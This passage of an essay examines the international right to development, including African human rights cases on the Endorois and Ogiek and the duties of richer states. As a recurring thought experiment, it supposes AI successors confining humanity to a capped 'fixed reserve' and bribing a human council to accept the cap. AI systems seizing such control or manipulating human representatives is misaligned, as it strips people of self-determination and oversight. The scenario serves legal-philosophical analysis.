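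The Expert Mechanism denies that the right is vague, saying that its main characteristics follow clearly from the wording of Article 1. In 2022 its then chair, Mihir Kanade, called the claim of vagueness a "false normative myth". Article 1 does settle a good deal. It names the holders of the right, entitles them to participate in, contribute to and enjoy development, and ties development to all other human rights. But Beetham's objection concerns violations, and Article 1 sets no threshold below which a state has violated the right. The Expert Mechanism has not set one for the duties between states either. According to Mussi, its 2025 study of development cooperation sets out principles but no minimum level of aid or binding financial commitment.

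A stronger reply is that other rights were also vague at first. The 1966 Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights recognises a right to adequate food in general terms. In 1999 the committee that monitors the Covenant explained what this right requires: states must not cut off people's access to food, must stop companies and individuals from doing so, and must provide food directly when people cannot obtain it for reasons beyond their control. A vague right can therefore become specific when a body with authority interprets it. The Declaration created no such body, and governments spent much of the following years repeating their positions. *Revitalising United Nations Work on Human Rights and Development* (Alston, 1991) describes the legal debate of the 1980s as "sometimes rather sterile".

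A 1988 article by Philip Alston contains some of the harshest descriptions of the right, though they reflect the Reagan administration's opinions, not his own. In a passage that Marks quotes, Alston says the administration saw the right as "the antithesis of a large part of its foreign policy" and as little more than a rhetorical exercise. Mussi cites the same article to support the view that the right to development is a human right in itself.

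### Does it add anything?

Critics who call the right redundant start from the bundle reading. They say that if the right merely combines those in the two Covenants, it is a "right to everything" and adds nothing to them. Villaroman rejects this conclusion but thinks supporters invited it. He blames two official UN reports, from 1979 and 1982, for endorsing the idea of a synthesis. He also finds it tautological for Sengupta's definition to say that a rights-based process leads to the realisation of human rights, since such a process realises them by definition. And he struggles to think of anything people value that the definition leaves out.

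Sengupta answers that the components depend on one another, so violating any one of them violates the whole right. In Plan B, the smallholders whom the police hold without a hearing already have a complaint under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, without invoking the right to development. The composite right changes the verdict on the plan, because the government can no longer present the farms and schools as a success for development and treat the detentions as a separate problem. That matters to a parliament or a lender choosing between plans, though it may do little for the people detained.

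The right to development adds more where the older rights are weakest, in relations between states. A right to food does not by itself give anyone a say in trade policy, and a right to education does not oblige a foreign government to remove obstacles to another country's progress. Villaroman would drop the right's individual dimension and make it a bundle of norms that already bind states in their dealings with one another, rather than a bundle of individual human rights. This version is more likely to be binding, but the villager would lose her claim against her own government.

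The United States made a related objection in 2003, when its delegation said that the right to development was not a "fundamental", "basic" or "essential" human right. It regarded economic, social and cultural rights as aspirations that states realise gradually, without having a matching legal duty, and concluded that states had no obligation to guarantee the right to development either. Marks replies that other rights are also realised gradually. A country needs money, trained staff and many years to build fair courts and a decent police force, just as it does to build a health service, yet few people would conclude that the right to a fair trial is only an aspiration.

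### An excuse for repression?

The most serious criticism is that governments use the right to justify abuses. The legal scholar Anne Orford, whom Villaroman quotes, calls it "something of a mantra for states" that want to put economic development ahead of human rights and to legitimise authoritarian policies. Novak raised the same worry in 1981, when he said the United States could not accept that a people must wait for an ideal economic order before it could have full civil and political rights.

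Under the Declaration's preamble, promoting some rights cannot justify denying others, and under Article 9(2) nobody may read the Declaration as permitting acts "aimed at the violation" of the rights in the Universal Declaration or the Covenants. The words "aimed at" leave a small gap, because a government might say that its plan aims at growth and that any violations are side effects. The preamble closes this gap by ruling out the justification whatever the government's aim, although a preamble has less weight than an article.

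Article 6 goes further and calls on states to give "equal attention and urgent consideration" to both sets of rights, and to remove obstacles to development that result from failing to observe them. Repression therefore counts as an obstacle to development, so a government cannot consistently defend it as necessary for development. Sengupta's test also rules out that defense, because Plan B fails no matter how much food it produces.

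In 2003 the American delegate Joel Danies said his government had voted against that year's resolution because it still presented a lack of development as a justification for denying human rights. Marks replies that this is an inaccurate reading of the 1986 Declaration, but may be a fair criticism of delegations that misread it. If so, the remedy is to hold those delegations to the text their governments voted for.

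## Who can hold the right: a person, a people or all of humanity?

A government that defends repression as development usually claims to act for its people. Whether it can make that claim depends partly on who holds the right to development. The Declaration gives the right to persons and peoples but does not mention humanity as a holder.

Some writers think only the person can hold the right. The Rights Future's *People Not Peoples* argues that human rights must focus on the person, not the people they belong to, though it grants that history and sentiment favour the rights of peoples. The UN Human Rights Council's *Dimensions individuelles et collectives du droit au développement* (2024), a study by the Expert Mechanism, found that some governments still treat the right to development as purely individual. Supporters of this view fear that states would use a collective right to deny individual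 ones.

A purely individual right would do little for the humans in the fixed reserve, who each already have food, medicine and a vote. The would-be settlers want humanity to be able to expand, and it would be odd for one person to have a right to that. The political philosopher Peter Jones explains why in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If only one man in a nation had a right that the nation govern itself, his compatriots would live in a self-governing nation because he was entitled to it, and he would have a right over their lives that they themselves lacked. A single settler with a right to humanity's continued development would be in the same position, so if anyone has that right, it is a group.

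### "Their" right or "its" right

In 1999 Jones distinguished two conceptions of group rights. In the "collective" conception, the members hold the right together. In the "corporate" conception, the group holds it as a single entity with its own moral standing. Most writers use "collective" for any right that a group holds, so "joint" is a clearer word for a right that members share.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known definition of a joint right, which sets three conditions. First, the interests of human beings must justify placing somebody under a duty. Second, these must be interests that individuals have, as members of a group, in a public good, which is a good that every member can enjoy without leaving less for the others. Third, the right exists only if no single member's interest is enough on its own to justify the duty.

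Jones's example is a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways cannot oblige the city to build them, but the interest of all the pedestrians together might. Raz does not use a formula, but if interests simply add up, his idea is easy to write as one. Let *w* be the weight of one person's interest, *C* the weight of the burden on whoever has the duty, and *N* the number of people. The group has a right that none of its members has alone when

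*w* < *C* ≤ *N* × *w*.

According to Jones, pedestrians can hold a joint right even if they have nothing in common except their interest in walking safely. On that view, humanity could hold a joint right without a common language, a government or any sense of itself as a group. It would need only a shared interest strong enough to justify the burden on the AI successors.

But Raz's definition limits what humanity could claim. Energy is not a public good, because nobody else can heat a house with the energy the experimenters use. The absence of a permanent ceiling is a public good, since everyone in the reserve would have it and nobody would use it up. So a joint right supports the demand for a way to reopen the settlement better than it supports the demand for ten times the energy.

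The number of people also matters on Raz's account, and critics such as Denise Réaume and Yael Tamir object to that. If interests add up, ten million humans would have a claim only a thousandth as strong as that of ten billion. If AI successors had interests of their own, those could be added up too.

A group holds a corporate right as a unit, much as an individual holds a right, and the right does not depend on how many members the group has. Preda (2013), in *Group rights and shared interests*, describes this as the more traditional conception of group rights. Those who claim such a right for humanity must show that humanity is more than a collection of people. The philosopher Peter French contrasts people waiting at a bus stop, who are a mere collection, with organisations such as the Red Cross, which remain the same as members come and go. Humanity also survives changes in its membership,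 but it has no offices or procedure for making decisions. Preda accepts the theory that only beings capable of choice can hold rights, and on that theory humanity cannot yet hold a corporate right. Others, such as Keith Graham, require less, and Graham argues that a group can flourish or suffer injustice whether or not it can act.

The joint and corporate conceptions would lead to different answers in some versions of the story, though Jones's entry does not apply the distinction to humanity. If everyone in the reserve is content and nobody, now or later, would gain anything from expansion, a joint right has no interest to rest on. A corporate right might still exist, because some theorists, including Miodrag Jovanović, think a group can have value beyond what it contributes to its members' lives. But it is hard to say who would be worse off without expansion.

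Or suppose the first generation freely agreed to the cap. If humanity is a single lasting entity, its consent might bind it a century later, just as a state remains bound by treaties that earlier governments signed. If the right is joint, its holders change with every birth and death, and the people of the third generation never gave anything up. Dwight Newman sees this turnover as a problem for joint rights, but in the reserve it would be an advantage, because one generation could not sign away the claims of the others.

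The joint conception also fits the Declaration better, because the Declaration calls the right to development a human right. Jones points out that a corporate right is not plausibly a human right, since its holder is not a human being, whereas human beings can hold a joint right together.

### How African judges recognise a people

The African Charter gives rights to "peoples" but does not define the term. The African Court and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints under the Charter, have had to decide what it means case by case.

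In May 2009, in a case about Darfur, the African Commission acknowledged that the law on peoples' rights was "still very fluid". It looked for characteristics by which a people might identify itself or others might identify it. According to Mussi's summary of the decision, these include language, religion, culture, territory, a common history and "ethno-anthropological factors". In a racially diverse state, race can also help identify a people.

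Later that year the African Commission decided the case of the Endorois, a Kenyan community that the government said was not a people. The Commission saw an emerging consensus on the features that identify a people. Its list closely follows that of the UNESCO experts of 1989: history, race or ethnicity, culture, language, religion or ideology, territory and economic life. The Commission added "other bonds, identities and affinities", and referred to groups that suffer together from being deprived of their rights. The Endorois qualified because they were distinctive and considered themselves a distinct people with a common history, culture and religion. The Commission held that they were still a people even though some members did not identify with the community's traditions.

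Ndahinda, in the African Human Rights Law Journal, objects that this reasoning left questions unanswered and that the decision uses the names Endorois, Tugen and Kalenjin inconsistently. This is a real weakness, because a judge who cannot distinguish one community from another will find it hard to say who holds the right.

In 2017, the African Court used a much looser test in a case about the Ogiek, another Kenyan community. It took "peoples" to mean all populations "as a constitutive element of a State", including the ethnic groups and communities within them. Mussi calls this definition more simplistic than the Commission's. She concludes from the three cases that a people is a group with common traits, such as territory, language and culture, whose members live within a state's jurisdiction.

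The Expert Mechanism thinks no single definition of a people is possible, because peoples claim their rights in different situations. In the 2024 UN Human Rights Council study, it identifies the people by asking whose development has been obstructed. If an occupation, unlawful sanctions or abusive loan terms harm a country's entire population, that population may be the people. If a government harms one community, that community may be the people. The Mechanism still uses the list of features as a guide. Sharing one or two features is not enough, so believers who share a religion across several countries are not a people. But a group that lost its language through colonisation can still be one.

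### Humanity, feature by feature

Nobody drew up these tests with humanity in mind. The table applies them to humanity as it is now and to the humans in the fixed reserve.

| Feature | Humanity now | Humans in the fixed reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Common history | Partly: a common origin, then many separate and often hostile histories | Yes, since the handover to AI systems |
| Racial or ethnic identity | No | No, unless being human counts as one |
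| Common culture | No | Probably not |
| Common language | No | Not necessarily |
| Shared religion or ideology | No | No |
| Link to a territory | Yes, the Earth, though states divide it | Yes |
| Common economic life | Partly, through trade | Yes, because everyone depends on one energy supply |
| Awareness of being a people | Weak | Probably stronger |
| Institutions that express it | The UN, whose members are states | Local councils |
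| Outsiders to be distinguished from | None so far | The AI systems |

Humanity now scores poorly because it has a territory but only part of several other features. The humans in the reserve score better, mainly because they share a situation and have non-human neighbours. They still lack a common culture, and the story describes no government that covers them all.

The Court's definition in the Ogiek case raises a different difficulty, because it makes a people part of a state, and humanity is not part of any state. The cases concerned communities' complaints against their own governments, so the judges had no reason to consider a group larger than a state. Their wording excludes humanity, but this may be only because of the kind of disputes that reached them.

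Colonies offer a better precedent. As the 2024 UN study explains, claims to independence from colonial rule rested on treating everyone in the territory as one people. Namibia's inhabitants belonged to several ethnic groups and spoke many languages, but they did not have to merge into one culture before claiming independence from South Africa. They shared a territory, and an outside power controlled all of it. The humans in the reserve would be much more like the Namibians than like the Endorois.

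The analogy is limited because the Namibians wanted a place among existing states, under rules those states had already accepted. It is also awkward, because if humanity becomes a people only when outsiders control its future, it gains the right at about the time it loses the power to insist on it. A joint right in Jones's sense would avoid this problem, since humans already share an interest in keeping their future open.

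Smaller peoples need not lose their rights if humanity also becomes a people, because international law already allows peoples to overlap. In its opinion on the secession of Quebec, which the UN study quotes, the Supreme Court of Canada said that a people may be only part of a state's population. A Sami herder can belong to the Sami people and to the people of Sweden, and could belong to humanity too. The harder problem is conflict between these overlapping peoples, as when a world council agrees to give up a forest that one community lives in. Salomon and Sengupta (2003), in *The Right to Development*, warn that within countries, development that serves the majority may still violate the rights of minorities and indigenous peoples.

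### Does the law already give humanity rights?

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a binding treaty, names humanity as a holder of rights. Article 136 declares the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its minerals the "common heritage of mankind". Under Article 137, all rights in those minerals are "vested in mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority, an organisation of states, acts on mankind's behalf. The convention has about 170 parties, not including the United States. The 1979 Moon Agreement also declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but it has fewer than twenty parties, none of which has landed people on the Moon.

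Lawyers disagree about whether "mankind" in the convention holds rights itself or is a convenient name for all states together. Under the convention, humanity can act only through the Authority. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered who could claim compensation if mining damaged the seabed. It found no provision that explicitly allowed the Authority to claim, but said one could argue that the power was implicit in its role of acting for mankind. So even where a treaty gives humanity rights, it is uncertain whether anyone can demand compensation on humanity's behalf.

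These rights are also narrow. They cover minerals in particular places and restrain states and companies from taking those minerals for themselves, but they do not entitle humanity to a rising standard of living or a say in its own future.

UNESCO's General Conference came closer to that subject in November 1997, when it adopted the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. Article 2 calls for every effort to ensure that future generations enjoy full freedom of choice over their political, economic and social systems. A settlement that nobody could ever reopen would be hard to reconcile with that freedom. Article 3 asks present generations to strive for the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". But as a declaration, the text does not bind states, and although it assigns responsibilities to present generations, it gives future generations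 no rights.

The Universal Declaration of Humankind Rights lists six rights that belong to humanity, including rights to sustainable development and to determine its own destiny. Together, these two come closer to a right to open-ended development than anything in the law of the sea. A group led by Corinne Lepage, a former French environment minister, wrote the declaration in 2015 at the request of President François Hollande, ahead of the Paris climate conference. Cities, bar associations and campaign groups have signed it, but the UN General Assembly has not adopted it. It has no legal force, but it is evidence of what its drafters thought the law should become.

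Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a Brazilian judge who served on the International Court of Justice from 2009 until his death in 2022, argued in *International Law for Humankind* that humankind had already become a subject of international law alongside states, organisations, peoples and individuals. He accepted that its means of acting and being represented were still at an early stage, but he did not think this prevented it from having rights. An infant, similarly, can own a house without being able to sell it. He appealed to humankind's survival again in 2016, in his dissent when the Court declined to hear the Marshall Islands' cases against three nuclear powers. Under the Court's statute, scholars' writings are only a subsidiary means of determining the law, and a dissenting opinion does not decide a case.

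His distinction between having a right and being able to exercise it is logically persuasive and has some legal support in the seabed treaty, but it does not establish that humanity has a right to development. The 2024 UN study suggests, more modestly, that recognising collective rights could help address problems that concern all of humanity, such as the climate crisis. It also notes that the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development uses the word "humanity" vaguely.

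### Who would speak for humanity?

Humanity cannot attend a negotiation. Some person or body would have to speak for it, and could profit at everyone else's expense.

Governments have faced this accusation for as long as the right to development has existed. Jones describes the same worry about smaller groups, where new rights may strengthen a traditional elite and leave women or dissenters worse off. He says the danger is greatest in groups that people do not choose to join and cannot easily leave. This concern applies to humanity as a whole, since nobody can leave it.

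The seabed has produced a dispute of this kind. Under the convention's rules, the Authority reserves some mining areas for developing countries. Subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, acquired exploration contracts in such areas, with Nauru and Tonga as sponsors. In 2022 the New York Times reported that the Authority had given the firm data that helped it choose valuable sites. The Authority denied wrongdoing. Whoever is right, a body that acts for "mankind as a whole" has its own staff and budget, and companies seek its favour.

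A council speaking for the humans in the reserve would face stronger temptations. Suppose it has two hundred members, and the AI systems offer to let them distribute all of humanity's energy if they accept a permanent cap. The members would gain enormous power over other humans by giving up something that mostly matters to people not yet born. The AI systems would also have a reason to prefer a council that asked for little.

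According to the Expert Mechanism, individuals and peoples hold the human right to development, and states do not. A state has only derived rights, which it exercises on behalf of its population against other states, international organisations and others who obstruct development. It may never use them against its own people's interests. The study bases this on Article 2 of the Declaration, which ties a state's right to make development policy to the well-being and participation of the whole population. A human council could have derived rights on the same terms, which would let it press the AI systems for a larger share but not silence the settlers in humanity's name.

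Because the right also belongs to individuals, each person would have a claim against the council as well. When one person's right to development conflicts with a people's, the Expert Mechanism would apply the ordinary rules for limiting human rights. A restriction must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and it must be necessary and proportionate. If a council cut off a critic's energy in order to appear united, the restriction would probably be neither necessary nor proportionate.

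This reply works well against a council that mistreats people and less well against one that settles for too little. Under Raz's third condition, no single person's interest is enough to oblige the AI systems to lift the ceiling, so if the council drops the claim, no one person can revive it. Large numbers of people might revive it together, since the UN study accepts that people with a common interest can bring group claims even if they are not a people. In the Endorois case, two private organisations brought the claim on behalf of the community's own council, so the community did not rely on Kenya's government to speak for it.

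Giving the right only to individuals would create the opposite danger. AI systems could offer each human a comfortable personal payment for giving up any claim to expansion. Most people might accept, since one person's refusal would make almost no difference to humanity's future, and the claim would disappear one person at a time. A jointly held right would prevent this, because no one could sell it separately. The 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development named both persons and peoples to end a dispute between North and South, but humans facing AI successors would have their own reasons to keep both holders.

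## Have courts been able to enforce the right?

To win a case, a people that clearly holds the right to development must also have standing, which is permission to bring a complaint before the court. The law must define a duty clearly enough for a judge to say that somebody broke it. The court must have authority over whoever broke it, and there must be something useful it can order them to do.

Suppose rice farmers in a poor country want to sue a rich country whose subsidies have pushed down the price of their crop. The farmers probably do not count as a people, and their own government may not want to act for them. No text defines how large a subsidy must be to violate the right to development. Several other countries also subsidise rice, so a judge would have to divide the blame between them, and the rich country would first have to accept the judge's authority. A village that its own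 government has driven off its land has a much simpler case, because a judge can tell who took the land and order its return.

Lawyers have tested the right mainly in Africa, where Article 22 of the African Charter makes it binding and people can complain about violations. The Arab Charter also contains the right, but its supervisory committee only reviews reports from governments. The African Commission can only make recommendations, but the African Court, which began work in 2006, issues legally binding judgments.

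### The Endorois and Lake Bogoria

The Endorois, a community of about 60,000 people, herded cattle around Lake Bogoria in Kenya's Rift Valley for centuries. The area has good pasture and salt licks that keep cattle healthy, and the Endorois believe that the spirits of their dead live on in the lake. In 1973 the government turned the land into a game reserve.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights set out the community's account of what followed in its decision *Centre for Minority Rights Development (Kenya) and Minority Rights Group International* (2009). Wildlife officials told some of the elders that 400 families would get plots of fertile land and the Endorois would receive 25 per cent of the tourist revenue and 85 per cent of the jobs. In 1986, 170 of the families received some money towards the cost of moving. President Daniel arap Moi, who was also the local member of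 parliament, ordered the authorities in 1994, and again a year later, to honour the agreement, but his orders had no effect.

The Endorois then sued in Kenya and lost. In 2002 the High Court held that they had given up any legal claim when the land became a reserve, and that the 1986 payments had settled whatever the authorities owed. The case also failed because the judges could not identify who held the right. They said they could not consider a community's collective right to property because nobody had shown them a "proper identity of the people" affected.

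In 2003 two organisations took the complaint to the African Commission on behalf of the Endorois Welfare Council. Kenya ignored repeated requests to respond on whether the Commission could hear the case, and in 2005 the Commission went ahead. According to the community, the government allowed ruby mining on the land and sold parts of it while the case was pending, although the Commission had asked it to stop.

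Kenya eventually defended itself on the merits. It said the Endorois elected councillors to the county councils that ran the reserve, and that the councils spent the revenue on projects for everyone in the area. It pointed to its programmes to provide free primary schooling and raise rural incomes. It also argued that a community in a democracy should contribute to wider society and not look after itself at the expense of others. The last argument has some force, since the Endorois' neighbours have a right to development too.

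The Commission did not accept that elections had given the Endorois enough say. It found that officials had presented the reserve as a decision already made. Kenya did not dispute that the community's representatives could not read the documents. The representatives also believed that their people could return with their cattle. Many families stayed until 1986 because they did not understand that the eviction was permanent.

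### The test in paragraph 277

In paragraph 277 of its decision, the Commission set out the test that lawyers now cite most often. The right to development is both a means and an end, and "a violation of either the procedural or substantive element constitutes a violation" of it. A government therefore violates the right if it either fails to consult people or leaves them poorer.

Kenya failed on both counts. Its consultations were inadequate, and the Endorois lost pasture, clean water and any share in the reserve's income; elders commonly reported losing more than half their cattle. The Commission therefore did not need its rule that failing either element violates the right. That rule matters more for people like the humans in the fixed reserve, who live well but had no part in setting their share, because they would have to rely on the procedural element alone. The Endorois decision supports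 them in principle, but it did not apply the rule to such a case.

In the same paragraph, the Commission lists the five criteria from Sengupta's definition, including participation and transparency, with equity and choice as overarching themes. It attributes the list to the complainants and "notes" it without expressly adopting it. Mussi adds freedom of choice as a sixth criterion and concludes that failing any one of the six would violate the right. The Commission gives some support for the sixth in the next paragraph, where it says that freedom of choice must be part of the right. But it applies its either/or rule to process and substance, and never says that a lapse in transparency alone, for instance, would violate the right. Mussi also points out that the paragraph listing the criteria sets no threshold for when a state has fulfilled the right.

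The decision is more demanding about projects with a major impact on Endorois territory, for which the state must obtain the community's free, prior and informed consent, according to its customs. This goes further than a right to be consulted or to influence the outcome, although it applies only to a people's own territory. The Commission also faults Kenya for failing to get the consent of "all the Endorois". Taken literally, this would give every member a veto, but the reference to customs makes it more likely that the community may decide in its own way.

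The Commission also held that giving the Endorois food aid was not enough, because their "capabilities and choices" had to improve. In reaching these conclusions, it drew on two articles of the 1986 Declaration to interpret the Charter, which does bind Kenya.

The African Commission found violations of the rights to religion, property, culture, natural resources and development. It recommended that Kenya:

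- recognise Endorois ownership and return the land
- give the community unrestricted access to the lake for grazing and ceremonies
- pay compensation for all its losses
- pay royalties from existing businesses and make sure that Endorois people benefit from jobs in the reserve
- register the Endorois Welfare Council
- discuss implementation with the complainants and report within three months.

Kenya registered the council, which required little of it. In 2013 the Commission adopted a resolution urging it to carry out the other recommendations. The government appointed a task force the following year, but gave the Endorois no seat on it, and its term ended without a settlement. There is no public sign that Kenya has since returned the land.

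### The Ogiek and a binding judgment

Kenya could say that the Commission had only made recommendations, but it could not say this about the case of the Ogiek, hunter-gatherers and beekeepers who have long lived in the Mau Forest. *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority* (2026), an article by Claridge, the Ogiek's lead counsel in the earlier stages, puts their number at about 52,000. In October 2009 the government gave them 14 days to leave. The Commission asked it to suspend the eviction and, after getting no response, took the case to the African Court in 2012. The Ogiek could not have gone there themselves, because Kenya has not agreed to let individuals or organisations bring cases against it directly.

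On 26 May 2017 the Court found that Kenya had violated seven articles of the Charter, including Article 22. It reasoned that Kenya had harmed the Ogiek's economic, social and cultural development by repeatedly evicting them without effective consultation, and that it had not involved them in planning the health, housing and other programmes that affected them. Kenya had argued that it was protecting the forest, but the Court found no evidence that the Ogiek had destroyed it, according to The Standard's *Nine years after historic court win, Ogiek are still fighting*.

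The Court ruled on remedies in a second judgment, on 23 June 2022. It awarded the Ogiek 57.85 million Kenyan shillings for material harm and 100 million for moral harm, a total of $1.21 million according to The Citizen, a Tanzanian newspaper. That is about $23 for each Ogiek. The Court also ordered Kenya to identify the Ogiek's ancestral land with their help and give them collective title to it, which was worth far more to them than the money.

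In *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya* (2025), the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights issued its first order on whether a state had complied with a judgment. In the order, dated 4 December 2025, the Court reviewed its earlier orders one by one.

| What the Court ordered in 2022 | What it found in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pay 157.85 million shillings | No payment |
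| Map the ancestral land and grant collective title | No title, and no clear plan for granting one |
| Open talks with companies and others holding leases on the land | Kenya had not begun to identify the leases |
| Fully recognise the Ogiek as an indigenous people within a year | Partial: the 2019 census had counted them separately |
| Set up a development fund and a committee to run it within a year | Neither existed |
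| Publish the judgments within six months | Kenya had not published them |
| Report on progress within a year | Kenya reported almost two years late |

Kenya said that rival groups claimed to speak for the Ogiek, that other communities lived in the forest, that money was short and that a change of government had caused delays. Some of these problems are real, especially the first two, and a fair land settlement would take years under any government. But they do not explain why Kenya failed to publish the judgments, which would have cost very little. Claridge reports that Kenya cited cases from the Americas at the hearing to argue that compliance with such rulings can take eight to eleven years.

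Kenya also acted against the judgments. ESCR-Net, a network of human rights organisations, counts about 600 Ogiek evicted in 2020 and about 700 in 2023. The Commission told the Court that armed guards burned houses and schools during the 2023 evictions. Some Ogiek asked a Kenyan court for protection, but in May 2024 it dismissed their claim because the Mau is legally a public forest. The High Court had dismissed the Endorois' claim for much the same reason 22 years earlier. The African Court reminded Kenya that a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of its international obligations, but Kenyan police and land registries are accountable to Kenyan courts.

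The African Court declined to issue an emergency order against further evictions, but it told Kenya to comply immediately and to report again within six months. In September 2026 the Ogiek's development organisation, OPDP, and two allied groups, Land is Life and MADRE, complained in their *Joint Submission to the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women* that Kenya had still not fully implemented the judgments. By late November the finance ministry was consulting the public on draft rules for managing the award, according to Sayagie's *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund*.

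Four years after the Court fixed the sum, Kenya was still working out how to hold the money. The Court cannot seize a state's assets or send anyone to demarcate a forest. It reports disobedient states to the African Union, whose member governments decide what to do. Claridge welcomes the new supervision but calls it "structurally incomplete" for this reason. She cites research on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has supervised its own judgments for much longer, showing that hearings and reporting raise compliance by roughly 3 per cent a year.

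### Congo's complaint against its neighbours

In both cases, the people complained against their own government, Kenya. The Commission had also found foreign states in violation of Article 22, six years before the Endorois decision. In 1999 the Democratic Republic of the Congo complained that troops from Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda had occupied its eastern provinces, killed and raped civilians, and looted minerals. In 2003 the Commission found that the three states had violated many Charter rights. They had violated the right to development by depriving the Congolese people of their natural resources. The Commission called on the three states to withdraw their troops and recommended reparations.

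This decision shows that states can owe duties under Article 22 to a people outside their borders. But it concerns an invasion, which other rules of international law already prohibit, and none of the three invaders was rich. They broke a duty not to plunder their neighbour. The Commission did not say that they would have had to help Congo develop if they had not invaded.

Congo later obtained money from Uganda, in another court and on other legal grounds. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay $325 million for its conduct in the war, including $60 million for damage to natural resources, and Uganda paid the first instalment that year. Congo's separate case against Rwanda over the same war had failed in 2006 because Rwanda had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction over the dispute, so the judges never decided whether Rwanda was responsible.

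### Harm and failure to help

No court appears to have ordered a richer state to fund the development of a poorer people. Such a claim would not meet most of the requirements that the rice farmers also failed to meet. The African bodies have authority only over African states that have joined the system.

Claims about unequal spending have been hard to win, even against a people's own government. English-speaking Cameroonians complained to the African Commission that their government had neglected their region economically. In 2009 the Commission found several other violations but rejected the claim under Article 22. It said that a state must invest its resources as well as it can, and that this may not satisfy every part of the country. The Endorois, who won their case the same year, could point to land that the state had taken from them, whereas the Cameroonians were asking for a larger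 share of government spending, which they had never had.

When the Endorois and the Ogiek won under Article 22, they also won under the articles on property, culture and natural resources, and those articles could have supported most of the remedies. Courts in the Americas have given similar protection to indigenous land without any article on development. In the Saramaka case of 2007, on which the African Commission relied heavily, the Inter-American Court used the right to property to require consultation and a share in the benefits of gold mining. Article 22 therefore seems to have added little or nothing to what the rest of the Charter already required of Kenya.

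The case law would therefore help humanity most if AI successors seized something humans already had. The would-be settlers in the reserve have a claim more like the Cameroonians', because they want more than the share the AI systems gave them.

### Does a right need a court?

Critics of the right to development argue that where nobody can get a remedy, there is no right. This turns round the old legal maxim that where there is a right, there is a remedy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has made a careful version of the argument about rights to goods and services in general. If no institution has assigned the matching duties to anyone, a hungry person cannot say who has wronged her, and telling her that she has a right to food may be cruel. O'Neill's argument applies well to the duties of richer countries, because no text divides those duties among them.

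O'Neill's objection is about assigning duties, and a court is only one way to do that. A law could require each rich country to pay a fixed share of its income into a fund, and everyone would know who owed what even if no judge could hear a complaint. The draft covenant does not rely on courts, since its supervisory bodies would advise and assist states but not punish them.

Many other rights guided governments before judges enforced them. India's constitution of 1950 directed the state to try to provide free, compulsory education for all children up to 14 within ten years, in a chapter that no court could enforce. The state missed the deadline by decades, but the goal stayed in the constitution, and campaigners and lawyers kept citing it. In 1993 the Supreme Court recognised a right to education, and in 2002 parliament made it an enforceable right for children aged 6 to 14. Similarly, states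 adopted the Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights in 1966, but individuals could not complain to its committee until 2013, and then only against states that had accepted the procedure.

Amartya Sen argues that human rights are primarily ethical claims, which people can advance through public argument and campaigning as well as legislation, and that a right still exists even if it would make a poor law. This seems a correct account of what a right is. The Ogiek had a right to their forest before a court recognised it in 2017, and they will still have it even if Kenya never gives them title to the land.

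The Indian example is less encouraging as a prediction about the right to development, because Indian parents could vote and the government that failed to build schools could raise taxes and build them later. People in a poor country cannot vote in a rich one. Even the Ogiek, who can vote in Kenya and have two binding judgments in their favour, had received no money as of December 2025.

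## What do richer states owe, and would a treaty bind them?

Suppose a poor country grows and exports cocoa beans and wants to start making its own chocolate. Its main customer, a much richer country, could owe it very different things.

At a minimum, the richer country might have a duty not to obstruct, which would bar it from blockading the ports, bribing the agriculture minister or threatening sanctions if the factory opens. It might also have to reform trade and finance rules, for instance by dropping a 20 per cent import tax on chocolate when it charges nothing on raw beans. It might have to share technology by letting the factory use patented machinery on easy terms, or transfer resources by helping to pay for the factory.

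A state that obstructs nobody loses nothing by accepting a duty not to obstruct. Dropping the import tax on chocolate would hurt the richer country's chocolate makers but help its shoppers. Sharing the machinery would cost the patent owner money, and taxpayers would pay for the factory. When diplomats argue over "the duty to cooperate", one side may mean a duty not to block ports and the other a duty to provide money.

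Articles 3 and 4 of the Declaration support some of the four duties better than others. The duty not to obstruct has the firmest basis, because states must cooperate to remove obstacles to development and so can hardly be free to create them. The basis for reforming trade and finance rules is weaker. States have a duty to formulate international development policies, which could include tariffs, but the drafters wrote only that states "should" promote a new international economic order. Neither article mentions technology or money. The nearest passage calls international cooperation essential for providing developing countries with "appropriate means and facilities". Those words could cover a machine, a loan or a grant, but they do not specify who must provide it.

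Mussi counts richer states' duties among the most controversial parts of the Declaration, partly because meeting them fully would be expensive.

### Repair, fairer rules or help

A claim against richer states needs a reason, and the reason decides which states must pay and when they may stop.

Colonial wrongs are one possible basis for saying that richer states owe something to poorer ones. In 1825 France sent warships to Haiti, its former colony, and demanded 150 million francs, largely to compensate planters for land and for people who had freed themselves from slavery. France later reduced the sum, but Haiti had to borrow to pay it and did not finish repaying the loans until 1947. Haiti's claim for reparations is easy to state because the payer, the recipient and the amounts are on record.

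Most colonial harm left no such records. Most of the people who inflicted or suffered it are dead, and lawyers normally judge an act by the law in force at the time, which allowed much of colonial rule. Supporters of repair answer that states outlive their citizens. France still honours treaties that its nineteenth-century governments signed, so it can also inherit their debts. That is a good answer for France, but it doesn't show that Finland, a rich country that had no colonies, owes anything, and it gives little to Nepal, a poor country that was never a colony. A duty of repair also ends once the debtor has paid, even if the recipient is still poor.

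Many governments hesitate to endorse even statements about the past. On 25 March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a declaration that calls the trafficking and enslavement of Africans the gravest crime against humanity. The Swiss foreign ministry's list of votes, *abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026), records 123 states in favour, 3 against and 52 abstaining, including Switzerland. Some of those 52 may have objected to ranking one atrocity above others, so their abstentions are weak evidence of what they think about repair.

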